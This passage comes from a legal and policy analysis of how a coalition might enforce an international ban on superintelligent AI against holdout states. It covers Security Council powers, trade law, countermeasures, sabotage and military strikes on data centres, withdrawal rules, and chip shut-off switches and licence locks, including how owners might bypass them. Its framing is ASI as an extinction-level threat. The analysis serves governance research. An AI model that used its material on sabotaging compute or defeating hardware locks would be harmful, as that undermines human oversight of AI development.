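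The legal gap is probably the easier one to close. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and in 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. If five governments feared ASI enough to act, they could find that it was a threat too.

### Whether great powers may legislate for others

At the September meeting, Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominate the Council and might impose a self-serving approach to AI on everyone else. He complained that Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats and called for decisions by consensus, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. The complaint is convenient for Russia, which has a veto, but governments without one have made it too. In 2004 Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 as an elected member but objected that the Council could not legislate for the world. India said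 it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not joined.

The legal objection is that the UN Charter gave the Security Council power to deal with particular crises and left general rules to treaties, which each state may refuse. A second, democratic objection is that fifteen governments would be making rules for 193, and any of the permanent five could block enforcement against itself. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

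Supporters of a ban can reply that every member accepted the Council's powers when it joined the United Nations, and that the Charter does not limit those powers to particular crises. They can also argue that if ASI endangers everyone, letting a government refuse the ban would leave other countries with no say over a risk to their own survival.

The reply is persuasive only if the United States and China obey the same limits. Even then, both would keep their existing models, which are better than those most other countries have, so formally equal limits could still seem unfair. And a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept an argument that depends on it.

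The coalition could partly answer the objection through procedure. The sponsors of Resolution 1540 held an open debate in which about fifty states spoke, and then revised the text. A resolution on ASI could also expire unless the Council renewed it, so that a temporary emergency did not become permanent law. But any permanent member could then end the measure by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did in 2024 with the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

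### Whether the ban could become customary law

Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it also becomes customary law. For that to happen, states must generally and consistently follow the rule and accept that they are legally obliged to do so.

In 1969 the ICJ considered whether a treaty's rule on dividing the seabed bound West Germany, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. The court accepted that customary law can form quickly, but only if state practice is "extensive and virtually uniform" and includes the states whose interests the rule specially affects. It found too little practice of this kind, so the rule did not bind West Germany.

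For a ban on ASI, the specially affected states would be those with advanced chips and laboratories. A poor country's failure to train frontier models would count for little, because it could not have trained them anyway. The United States and China are racing to build more capable systems, so current state practice runs against a ban. States do not yet agree even on where to discuss AI. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union had objected.

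Disarmament law also offers little authority over states that have not agreed. In 1986 the ICJ said that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. Ten years later the court found no general customary ban on the use of nuclear weapons, although most states had joined the NPT. ASI might not count as an armament, but a government seeking military advantage from it would rely on these rulings.

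Even if a custom formed, a holdout could avoid it by objecting openly while the rule was developing and continuing to object afterwards. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. In 1951 the ICJ held that a supposed ten-mile limit on the lines states draw across bays could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. A holdout that kept quiet about the ban while the custom was forming might not qualify.

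A persistent objector cannot escape a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, lists the bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression among its examples, but no ban on a class of weapon. To create such a norm, a very large and representative majority of states would have to accept both the rule and its special status, which would leave a coalition few holdouts to bind.

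### The duty not to harm other countries

A more promising argument starts from a duty that already applies to every state. In the early twentieth century, sulphur fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the American border. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal awarded the United States compensation and limited the smelter's operation, which it could do because both governments had agreed to the arbitration.

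In July 2025 the ICJ applied the same duty to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion. It said that customary law obliges every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence, meaning serious and appropriate effort, to prevent significant harm to the climate. This includes regulating private companies. A non-party that cooperates as fully as a party may be able to cite that cooperation to show that it has met its duty. A non-party that does not cooperate has the full burden of showing that its policies are good enough. If a court applied this reasoning to AI, a holdout would have to justify its project.

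The duty applies even when the harm is uncertain. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover those with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Human extinction would be such a harm, and with about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of it amounts to an expected 80 million deaths.

But the commission's articles cover harm that crosses borders through an activity's physical consequences, and most of the cases concern pollution. A holdout could argue that a program spreading over the internet is different. This distinction seems weak if the program kills people, though no court has ruled on it.

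Evidence would be a bigger problem. In the climate case, the ICJ could rely on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main findings governments had approved line by line. Experts still disagree widely about the risk of extinction from AI. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, could narrow that disagreement, but governments that want to build the technology would have to accept a finding that the risk is real.

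The duty also requires care rather than a halt. A holdout could test its models, warn its neighbours, follow the best known safety methods and claim to have done enough. Advocates of a ban would answer that nobody knows how to make ASI safe, so the only careful course is not to build it. The case would largely depend on whether judges accepted the advocates' argument. If they did, the ruling would apply equally to American and Chinese laboratories.

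Such a case would be hard to bring before the ICJ, which can decide a dispute only if both states consent. Neither Russia nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, and the United States and France withdrew their acceptance decades ago. A majority of the General Assembly could instead ask for an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it could help the coalition argue that a holdout was breaking the law.

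### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

The coalition could lawfully take many of its measures even if the holdout had broken no law. States may refuse to sell goods, deny visas, end aid or recall ambassadors unless they have promised otherwise. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. In 1986 the ICJ found that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but did violate a friendship treaty between the two countries. A coalition would therefore have to check its members' existing treaties before cutting off trade.

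Some lawyers think heavy economic pressure is unlawful in itself. A 1970 General Assembly declaration says that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. In *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, Székely (2024) notes that the United States took this view when Arab states cut off oil in 1973 and 1974. He concludes that the law remains unclear on whether export controls count as economic coercion and whether such coercion is forbidden.

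The ICJ's ruling on Nicaragua seems the better guide, since the declaration is not binding and governments often impose embargoes. A coalition could still strengthen its position by asking a holdout to stop dangerous work instead of demanding that it join the treaty. Joining is a sovereign choice, but suppliers have an obvious interest in how a buyer uses their chips.

Some harsher measures would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a trade treaty or freezing a foreign central bank's reserves, which usually have immunity. A state may take them as countermeasures only in response to a breach of international law by the target. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the target complies. In 1978, a tribunal upheld American action against Air France flights after France allegedly broke an aviation agreement by stopping Pan Am from changing to a smaller aircraft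 in London on its way to Paris.

A state that never joined the ban would not break international law by ignoring it unless the coalition could prove a violation of customary international law or of the duty not to cause harm. Western governments that froze Russia's reserves in 2022 could cite its invasion of Ukraine as a breach. Even then, lawyers disagreed about whether countries that Russia had not attacked could take countermeasures. The coalition would have a much weaker case against a state that had only refused inspectors.

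Freezing the assets of individual executives or researchers is easier to justify internationally, but domestic courts may object. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freeze on the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had no fair chance to answer the evidence, even though the freeze carried out a Security Council sanction. Governments would therefore need evidence about each person that they were willing to show a court.

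### What trade law allows

All the possible holdouts except North Korea belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules generally forbid members from banning exports to one another or treating one member's goods worse than another's. Article XXI of the main agreement on goods exempts actions a member "considers necessary" to protect its essential security in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The agreement on services has a similar exception.

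A WTO panel interpreted the security exception for the first time in 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking its road and rail exports to Central Asia. Russia replied that a panel had no power to review a security measure. The panel disagreed and held that it could judge whether an emergency existed, which might mean armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability. A state may decide what its essential security interests are, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must be plausibly connected to the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine met the test.

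A state that refused to sell chips to a holdout known to be training a forbidden model would have a good defence under trade law, because the chips are directly connected to the training and an attempt to build ASI could reasonably count as an emergency. The defence would be doubtful if the holdout had merely declined to join the ban. In 2022, WTO panels rejected American security arguments for tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency serious enough. The United States denied that a panel could judge the matter and appealed to a body that had not had enough members to hear cases since 2019. A general tariff on a holdout's goods, like the one Nordhaus proposed for climate policy, would be harder to defend than a ban on chips, because most of the goods would have nothing to do with AI.

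The coalition could also ask the WTO for a waiver. WTO members granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a scheme against diamonds that finance rebel wars, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with outsiders. A waiver formally requires the support of three-quarters of the membership, or 125 of 166 members, but the WTO usually acts by consensus, which a holdout could block. Security Council sanctions would make a waiver unnecessary, because Article XXI also covers action under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

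### Nationals and exports abroad

A state may generally make laws for its own citizens wherever they are. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to apply their criminal law to what their nationals do anywhere, and a ban on ASI could copy this rule. States may also punish foreigners for some acts abroad that threaten their security, such as counterfeiting their currency. An attempt to build ASI might qualify, though governments would probably dispute it.

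Making such a law is much easier than enforcing it. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, the ICJ's predecessor gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad, but said that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. Police could arrest a researcher who came home, but not one who stayed in the holdout state. Extradition would rarely help, because most countries extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and some never extradite their own citizens.

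Export rules can also apply to goods after they leave the country. A government may make a buyer promise not to resell a chip, and cut off future supplies if the buyer resells it. American law goes further and covers some foreign-made chips produced with American technology. When Ronald Reagan applied similar controls to the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, the European Community called them contrary to international law. If the countries that make the chips and machines had all joined the ban, each could apply its own export law instead, and there would be much less to dispute.

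### Which measures would need new law

| Measure against a non-party | Lawful today? | What would make it safer or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Visa bans and an end to aid | Yes, unless a treaty forbids them | Little more |
| Refusal to sell chips or computing | Generally yes, with some risk under trade law | Evidence of a forbidden project |
| Import ban on AI services | Uncertain | Emergency, waiver or Council decision |
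| General tariff | Doubtful | Waiver or Council decision |
| Freeze on a central bank's reserves | Doubtful | Earlier breach or Council decision |
| Prosecution of a member's own nationals | Yes, for future conduct | Domestic legislation |
| Compulsory inspections or an order to stop | No | The holdout's consent or a Council decision |
| Sabotage or force | No, apart from self-defence | Council authorisation |

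The coalition could therefore start with chip controls and laws for its own citizens, which mainly need domestic legislation. Legal authority is weakest for compulsory inspections. Before any crisis, the coalition could prepare for a Security Council decision on them by agreeing on what evidence would show a threat to the peace and drafting the resolution.

The coalition would have to begin any court cases early. The ICJ's climate opinion came nearly 28 months after the General Assembly asked for it, and the WTO panel on Russia's transit rules reported about 31 months after Ukraine complained. In either period, a holdout with 10,000 H100s could complete seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If members gave different legal reasons for the same sanction, or their courts began releasing frozen assets, that would be a sign that the coalition's legal case was failing.

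## Deciding whether to use sabotage or force

A holdout could finish several large training runs before any court ruled against it. If its project seemed close to ASI, the coalition would have to decide whether to stop it directly. The MIRI draft calls this protective action, which covers sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks.

### What Article XII would permit

Article XII would let any party act on credible evidence that someone was trying to build ASI against the draft's rules, or was about to try. The target could be a state or a company, inside the agreement or outside it. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and it should be a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party would first try sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council.

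As soon as security allowed, the party would also have to publish a statement that explained the action's purpose, named its targets and set conditions for stopping. It would have to stop once the coalition certified that the work had ended, or once the holdout had verifiably given up or destroyed its chips. It could not use the action to take territory, overthrow a government or seize resources. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The executive council would review the action afterwards, and could respond to misuse with extra monitoring, a demand for AI hardware or a call for sanctions.

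Most arms-control treaties don't state threats of this kind. Scher and colleagues state theirs because they think the agreement depends on it, and because a written rule can also set limits.

Those limits have gaps. One party could decide alone to attack, since the review comes later. The council works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, but a holdout would have no right to that delay. Scher and colleagues hope five days is short enough that others would wait before acting. The promise not to retaliate also would not bind the holdout or its allies outside the ban.

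### Threats that need no US–China treaty

The middle-power proposal goes further legally: it would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could invoke self-defence. It argues that a state that automated AI research might gain a lead nobody could ever close, leaving its rivals no later chance to resist.

The proposal would apply this to superpowers too. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan honest about what stopping American development would take, but considers it impossible to win support for, because middle powers would have to threaten an ally's digital infrastructure. They would have no way to back out, and any member that deserted the others would gain a lot. This objection is much weaker if Washington and Beijing make the threat themselves.

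Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of sabotage could restrain the great powers without a treaty. If a state seemed about to gain permanent dominance or lose control of its AI, its rivals would disable the project to protect their own survival, and expecting this would deter states from trying. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to open them to inspection so that nobody attacks one that only serves customers. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but a ban might have to.

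In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney tests the argument on a scenario in which the United States races to build ASI and China tries to stop it. He guesses a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeded alone, a 60% chance that China would do enough damage to delay the project by six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. One of his doubts is that AI development has no obvious threshold for an attack, so a state could expand its project gradually without ever provoking one.

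A ban would set a red line, but holdouts might not believe the coalition would enforce it. Many existing models already exceed the draft's training limit, so a holdout might reasonably doubt that anyone would bomb it for training another. The coalition would have a better reason to attack a far larger project, but nobody knows how large a project must be to be dangerous.

Threats also work only while the other side's project is exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a regime based on such threats is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that no state can yet prevent sabotage or missile strikes on its data centres, especially strikes by a well-resourced rival, and that either could halt the work almost at once. If states could prevent such attacks, the threats would deter much less.

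### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. A state may still use force with the other state's consent, with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this to mean that the attack must have begun. Others think an older right to act slightly earlier survived the Charter. Karnavas's *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN* traces this view to Judge Schwebel's dissent in the 1986 Nicaragua case.

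The usual test for using force before being attacked comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The Statesman, an Indian newspaper, describes this as still the prevailing standard.

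A training run fits the test badly. A government that trains a model in its own data centre has attacked nobody and may not intend to, and any disaster that followed might be an accident. A four-month run leaves plenty of time for deliberation, and no one could prove beforehand that it would produce ASI. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, similarly judged China's development of AI "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

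Corn and Jensen think that some sabotage would fall below the legal threshold of force and might be lawful. But they add that it could still break the rule against coercing another state over matters that state may decide for itself. A coalition that sabotaged a project to make a government abandon it would come close to this kind of coercion.

Supporters of a looser test argue that a state should not have to wait until defence is impossible. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* favours judging imminence by context when weapons of mass destruction are involved, and finds that Israel's attack in June 2025 met that standard. Grimal and Pollard (2023) would allow force against some grave threats that are not imminent, partly because they expect AI to help governments calculate the consequences. The argument for acting at the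 last chance is stronger for ASI than for a bomb if advocates are right that building ASI would leave no safe interval before disaster.

Most lawyers still reject force against a danger that is not imminent. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* says that the Security Council treated Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor as unlawful, and that many mainstream lawyers rejected the same reasoning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The article defends Israel's 2025 attack on the different ground that the two countries were already at war. A coalition could rarely use that defence against a holdout. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame says in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes are always unlawful without Council authorisation. The Law Gazette notes that even under a relaxed test, the attacker must produce evidence that force was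 necessary.

A looser test for what counts as an armed attack is dangerous mainly because every state could use it. No ban exists yet, and American companies have the most advanced projects. If dangerous AI research counted as an armed attack, Russia or North Korea could claim a right to bomb data centres in Texas today. A government that expected extinction might break the law anyway, but it would be wiser to admit that it was making an exception than to change the rule for all states.

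### What force has achieved against weapons programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes have usually bought time, and sometimes made the target more determined.

| Attack | Damage | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Wrecked the reactor before it started up | Iraq expanded a secret programme, which the 1991 Gulf War and later inspections ended |
| Israel on a Syrian reactor, September 2007 | Destroyed a nearly finished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
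| Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, 2009–2010 | Broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's main plant | Iran replaced them and kept enriching |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged most enrichment plants | Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites |
| The war on Iran from February 2026 | Hit nuclear sites again | Still no access in November 2026 |

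The attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the most disputed case. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011, from Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists, that it spurred Saddam Hussein to commit people and money to a secret weapons programme. Iraq's earlier work had lacked direction, and the French-built reactor was poorly suited to making bombs under inspection. Defenders of the attack reply that Iraq might later have expelled the inspectors. Iraq also had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later, though it was getting closer.

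Syria had one reactor, which it had apparently built with North Korean help and could not easily replace. Israel did not admit to bombing it until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could deny that he had lost anything important and avoid retaliating. Article XII would make such a denial harder, because it requires a public statement. The statement helps other members check for abuse, but it can make the target's leader feel obliged to respond.

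Stuxnet caused no known deaths, but estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran's total output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. The worm also spread to around 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran.

The bombing of June 2025 did far more damage. Soon afterwards, American estimates of how long it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the attack began, but had not let inspectors in by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

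Inspectors also cannot account for a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, about 441 kilograms according to Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025). With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. In June 2026 the agency still had no information about the stockpile, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* cites a diplomat who said satellite images had shown no movement at the main nuclear sites since the war began. The attacks have therefore probably stopped most enrichment, but the outside world now knows much less about what Iran has.

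An attack on an ASI project might have a more lasting effect than one on Iran's centrifuges, because Iran could make its own replacements, whereas most holdouts could not replace AI chips if the coalition's chip controls held. But the coalition would have to act before training ended, because even a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro can fit on a single hard drive. Once a holdout had hidden a copy, destroying its data centre would limit how widely it could run the model but would not eliminate the model.

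### Holdouts with nuclear weapons

Russia, France, India and North Korea all have nuclear weapons, and governments have usually decided against attacking nuclear-armed states. In August 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on the nuclear sites of China, which had tested its first bomb five years earlier. The United States made its disapproval clear, and the Soviet Union never struck the sites.

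A country can deter an attack even without a tested bomb. When the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear complex in 1994, its commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months. President Bill Clinton chose to negotiate.

The danger from ASI might be great enough to change this choice. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, and an attack has a 50% chance of preventing that. The attack would save 40 million lives on average. If it carried a 5% risk of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, it would also kill 50 million on average, so the coalition should hold back. If the project's chance of killing everyone were 10%, the attack would save 400 million lives on average and look justified. These figures are invented, but experts' estimates of the danger differ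 by more than a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the answer.

Sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, since it may kill nobody and leave the victim unsure who was responsible. But sabotaging a nuclear power is dangerous in another way, because a government that found intruders in its military networks might think an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

### Scattered chips and mistaken intelligence

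A holdout could make an attack less effective by dividing its chips among many sites. Suppose it spread 10,000 H100s equally among twenty sites, and the coalition found and destroyed sixteen. The remaining 2,000 chips could still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months, compared with four months for all 10,000. The coalition would have gained more than a year, but it would have had to attack sixteen sites, and the holdout would probably regard that as war.

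The coalition could also attack a project that did not exist. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA argued that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for rockets, and they were right. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no active nuclear programme, but the United States invaded before they finished.

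AI chips are even easier to misread than Iraq's aluminium tubes, because the same chips can run permitted services or forbidden training. Many governments found the evidence against Iraq credible, so Article XII's requirement of credible evidence might not have prevented the war. The coalition could ask American and Chinese agencies to examine the evidence separately and act only if both agreed. Their rivalry would make a shared error less likely, but there might not be time for both reviews in an emergency.

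An attack can also make later mistakes more likely. Inspectors left Iraq just before American and British aircraft bombed it in December 1998, and did not return for almost four years. During that time, Western governments had to guess what Iraq was doing.

### Using the ban as a pretext

A member might use the ban as a pretext for attacking a country. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* treats the 2026 war on Iran as an attempt at regime change and part of a wider pattern, although American officials also spoke of nuclear weapons. Article XII forbids such aims, but a government can hide its real purpose.

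China could use the ban to justify sending forces into Taiwan, which would accept inspections without becoming a party. It could allege that a hidden cluster on the island was training a forbidden model, then send troops to seize it. Article XII prohibits permanent occupation but does not expressly rule out a temporary one, and China could veto any finding against itself. The United States would be unlikely to sign a text that allowed this. Requiring the whole council to approve any military action beforehand would remove the danger, but it would also let either superpower protect a holdout by withholding approval.

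An attack would put civilians at risk even if the attacker's motives were sincere. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may also run services for hospitals and banks. A lawyer told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, a whole facility can become a military objective once it makes an effective contribution to military action. A civilian laboratory training an AI model might make no such contribution, so the laws of war could protect it even if it were the coalition's main target.

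A holdout could also retaliate in kind. In March 2026 Iranian drones reportedly hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026), this is believed to be the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company. The MIRI draft would gather members' chips into declared facilities, which would make them easier to inspect but also easier to find and attack.

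### Whether a clear threat would make force unnecessary

Advocates answer many of these worries by saying that force would rarely be needed. If Anyone Builds It argues that the great powers should make their willingness to use it completely clear, because wars often start when a government misjudges what others will do. Even a leader who doubted the danger of ASI would then be unlikely to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. Syria's surrender of its declared chemical weapons after 2013 suggests that such threats sometimes work.

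Iran is a warning against relying on threats. American and Israeli leaders threatened for years to attack its nuclear programme, and it kept expanding anyway. A threat also needs a believable promise that a government that complies will be safe. Hours before the attack of February 2026, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said Iran had agreed never to hold material for a bomb, according to Middle East Eye. In November Iran told inspectors that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Western governments call this stonewalling. Whichever side is right, the threat is no longer producing inspections.

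A clear threat would therefore be most useful against a state with a few large data centres, no nuclear weapons and good reason to trust the coalition's promises. The UAE and Saudi Arabia come closest, but chip controls and sanctions are also most likely to work on them, so force would add least there, even though it would be safest to use. Russia and North Korea are harder to persuade, but threats against them are less believable. Advocates of force still have a point that a coalition should not rule it out entirely, since a holdout that felt sure of being left alone would have less reason to bargain.

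If a threatened holdout began moving chips underground, dividing them among military bases or expelling inspectors, that would suggest its government was preparing to survive an attack rather than give up its project. After an attack, renewed chip purchases or the disappearance of the project's leading researchers could mean the work had resumed elsewhere.

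## Keeping the coalition together when a major power leaves or shields a holdout

A threat of force or sanctions is believable only while the coalition enforcing the ban stays united. It could lose that unity if a member left, a great power protected a friendly holdout, or members tired of the effort and quarrelled.

### What a departing member would owe

Article XV of the MIRI draft would let a party leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The party would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. During that year, it would have to help inspectors certify that it could not build or run forbidden systems after leaving. It would also have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to a place the executive council approved, or make them permanently inoperable. It would still be exposed to protective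 action after leaving.

Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for exit duties this strict. They want such duties because one country leaving to race for ASI might lead others to follow. They concede that the consequences North Korea faced after leaving the NPT did not stop its weapons programme.

### How North Korea left the NPT

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Kerr's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* describes the first steps, which took about three months.

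| Date | What North Korea did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Admitted to enriching uranium, according to American officials, then denied having said so | An American-led consortium suspended fuel oil deliveries in November |
| 12 December | Said it would restart its frozen reactor and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras | The IAEA asked it to leave the equipment alone |
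| 22–24 December | Cut the seals and disrupted the cameras | The IAEA's board condemned the restart on 6 January |
| 27 December | Ordered inspectors to leave | They left on 31 December |
| 10 January 2003 | Announced immediate withdrawal | The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February |
| 10 April 2003 | Left the treaty, by the usual reckoning | The Council had met the day before and expressed concern |
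| October 2006 | Tested a nuclear weapon | The Council imposed broad sanctions five days later |

North Korea claimed it could leave the NPT at once because it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. *Text of North Korea’s Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), from the state news agency KCNA, cites a threat to the country's "supreme interests". Article XV uses the same phrase, and each government would judge for itself whether its interests were in danger.

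The Security Council did little in the months when it might have punished North Korea for leaving the NPT. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that China and Russia opposed the Council's involvement and that China stalled a statement criticizing North Korea. North Korea had also warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

### Who could make a superpower surrender its chips

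The world could not make North Korea give up one small reactor, so it would struggle to collect a superpower's chips. The United States has about 12 million H100-equivalents on its soil and China about 1.7 million. If each held back 1% of its chips, the United States could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days and China in about ten weeks. Either could finish well within the notice period if it expelled the inspectors or hid the chips from them.

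Other members could refuse to sell new chips and chipmaking machines to the departing power. That would eventually hurt either superpower, but it would not remove the chips it already had. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also hesitate to punish the United States while they relied on it for defence. Neither superpower could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war.

The council's voting rule creates another problem, because a superpower that had given notice would still be a party for a year and could veto any proposed destination for its chips. If it did, it would have to destroy the chips or break the agreement. Replacing the American stock at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost about $380 billion. Few presidents would agree to give up those chips while China kept its own.

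A government that left the coalition to build ASI would therefore probably ignore the surrender rule. The rule could still give warning, because refusing to start moving or destroying chips would reveal the government's intentions, possibly while inspectors were still in the country.

### Shut-off switches, licences and foreign data centres

Scher and colleagues suggest three stronger arrangements, though their draft adopts none. In the first, American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's large computing clusters, so that either government could permanently shut off the other's chips. A power that left the agreement then couldn't keep its computing capacity just by refusing to hand it over.

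But a state could use its own kill switch first, disabling its rival's chips as it began a secret project. A hacker or a false alarm could also shut down services that hospitals and banks need. The subject is already sensitive in China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches or back doors.

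The second arrangement would use licences instead of a shut-off signal. New chips would contain hardware locks and need regular approval from several parties to keep working. If approvals lasted 30 days, for example, a departing state's chips would stop within a month, even if it cut their connection to the outside world. The licences would not affect the millions of chips already in use, and any party able to withhold approval could do so during a trade dispute.

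Both arrangements also depend on locks that a government cannot remove from chips in its possession. Scher and colleagues think current remote-monitoring technology probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass it. A superpower could assign hundreds of engineers to finding a way around it, and they might start long before it gave notice.

Under the third arrangement, the superpowers would keep important clusters in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the ban. This avoids the need for perfect locks, but the host would have to defy a superpower that had just left the ban. The host might also keep the chips and become a holdout itself. Moving the whole American stock of chips would be impractical, since 12 million H100s would need more than 12 gigawatts of power, more than France's average electricity exports.

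Licences for new chips seem the most promising of the three, because they would cover a growing share of chips as old ones wore out. The superpowers could test them on a few commercial clusters before relying on them. But in the first years of a ban, nothing would reliably stop either superpower from leaving with its chips.

### When a great power protects a client

A great power can also stay in an agreement and weaken it to help a friendly state. China and Russia voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. From 2009, a panel of eight experts reported on how well states were enforcing the sanctions. In *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) explain that many governments used the panel's reports to improve their customs checks, and companies used them to avoid breaking sanctions.

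Support for the North Korea sanctions panel weakened gradually. In 2021 its Chinese member added dissenting footnotes to a report. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Russia tried to narrow the panel's work in 2023. The next year Russia asked for the sanctions themselves to expire annually unless the Council renewed them, which would have let Russia end them with one veto. The United States refused, and on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained.

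Russia called the panel biased. Western governments replied that Russia wanted to hide its purchases of North Korean weapons, which the panel had begun to examine. Their explanation fits the timing, since Russia had supported the sanctions when they did it little harm and turned against the monitors when it needed the weapons. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites an estimate that sanctioned Russian ships had carried 8 million to 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea since mid-2023.

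China's abstention also matters for a ban. The United States, Japan and South Korea offered to publish fewer of the panel's reports, hoping that Beijing would restrain Moscow. Chinese diplomats said they lacked the leverage to do so. Under a ban on ASI, China might likewise decline to use its influence with Russia to support enforcement, even if it followed every rule itself.

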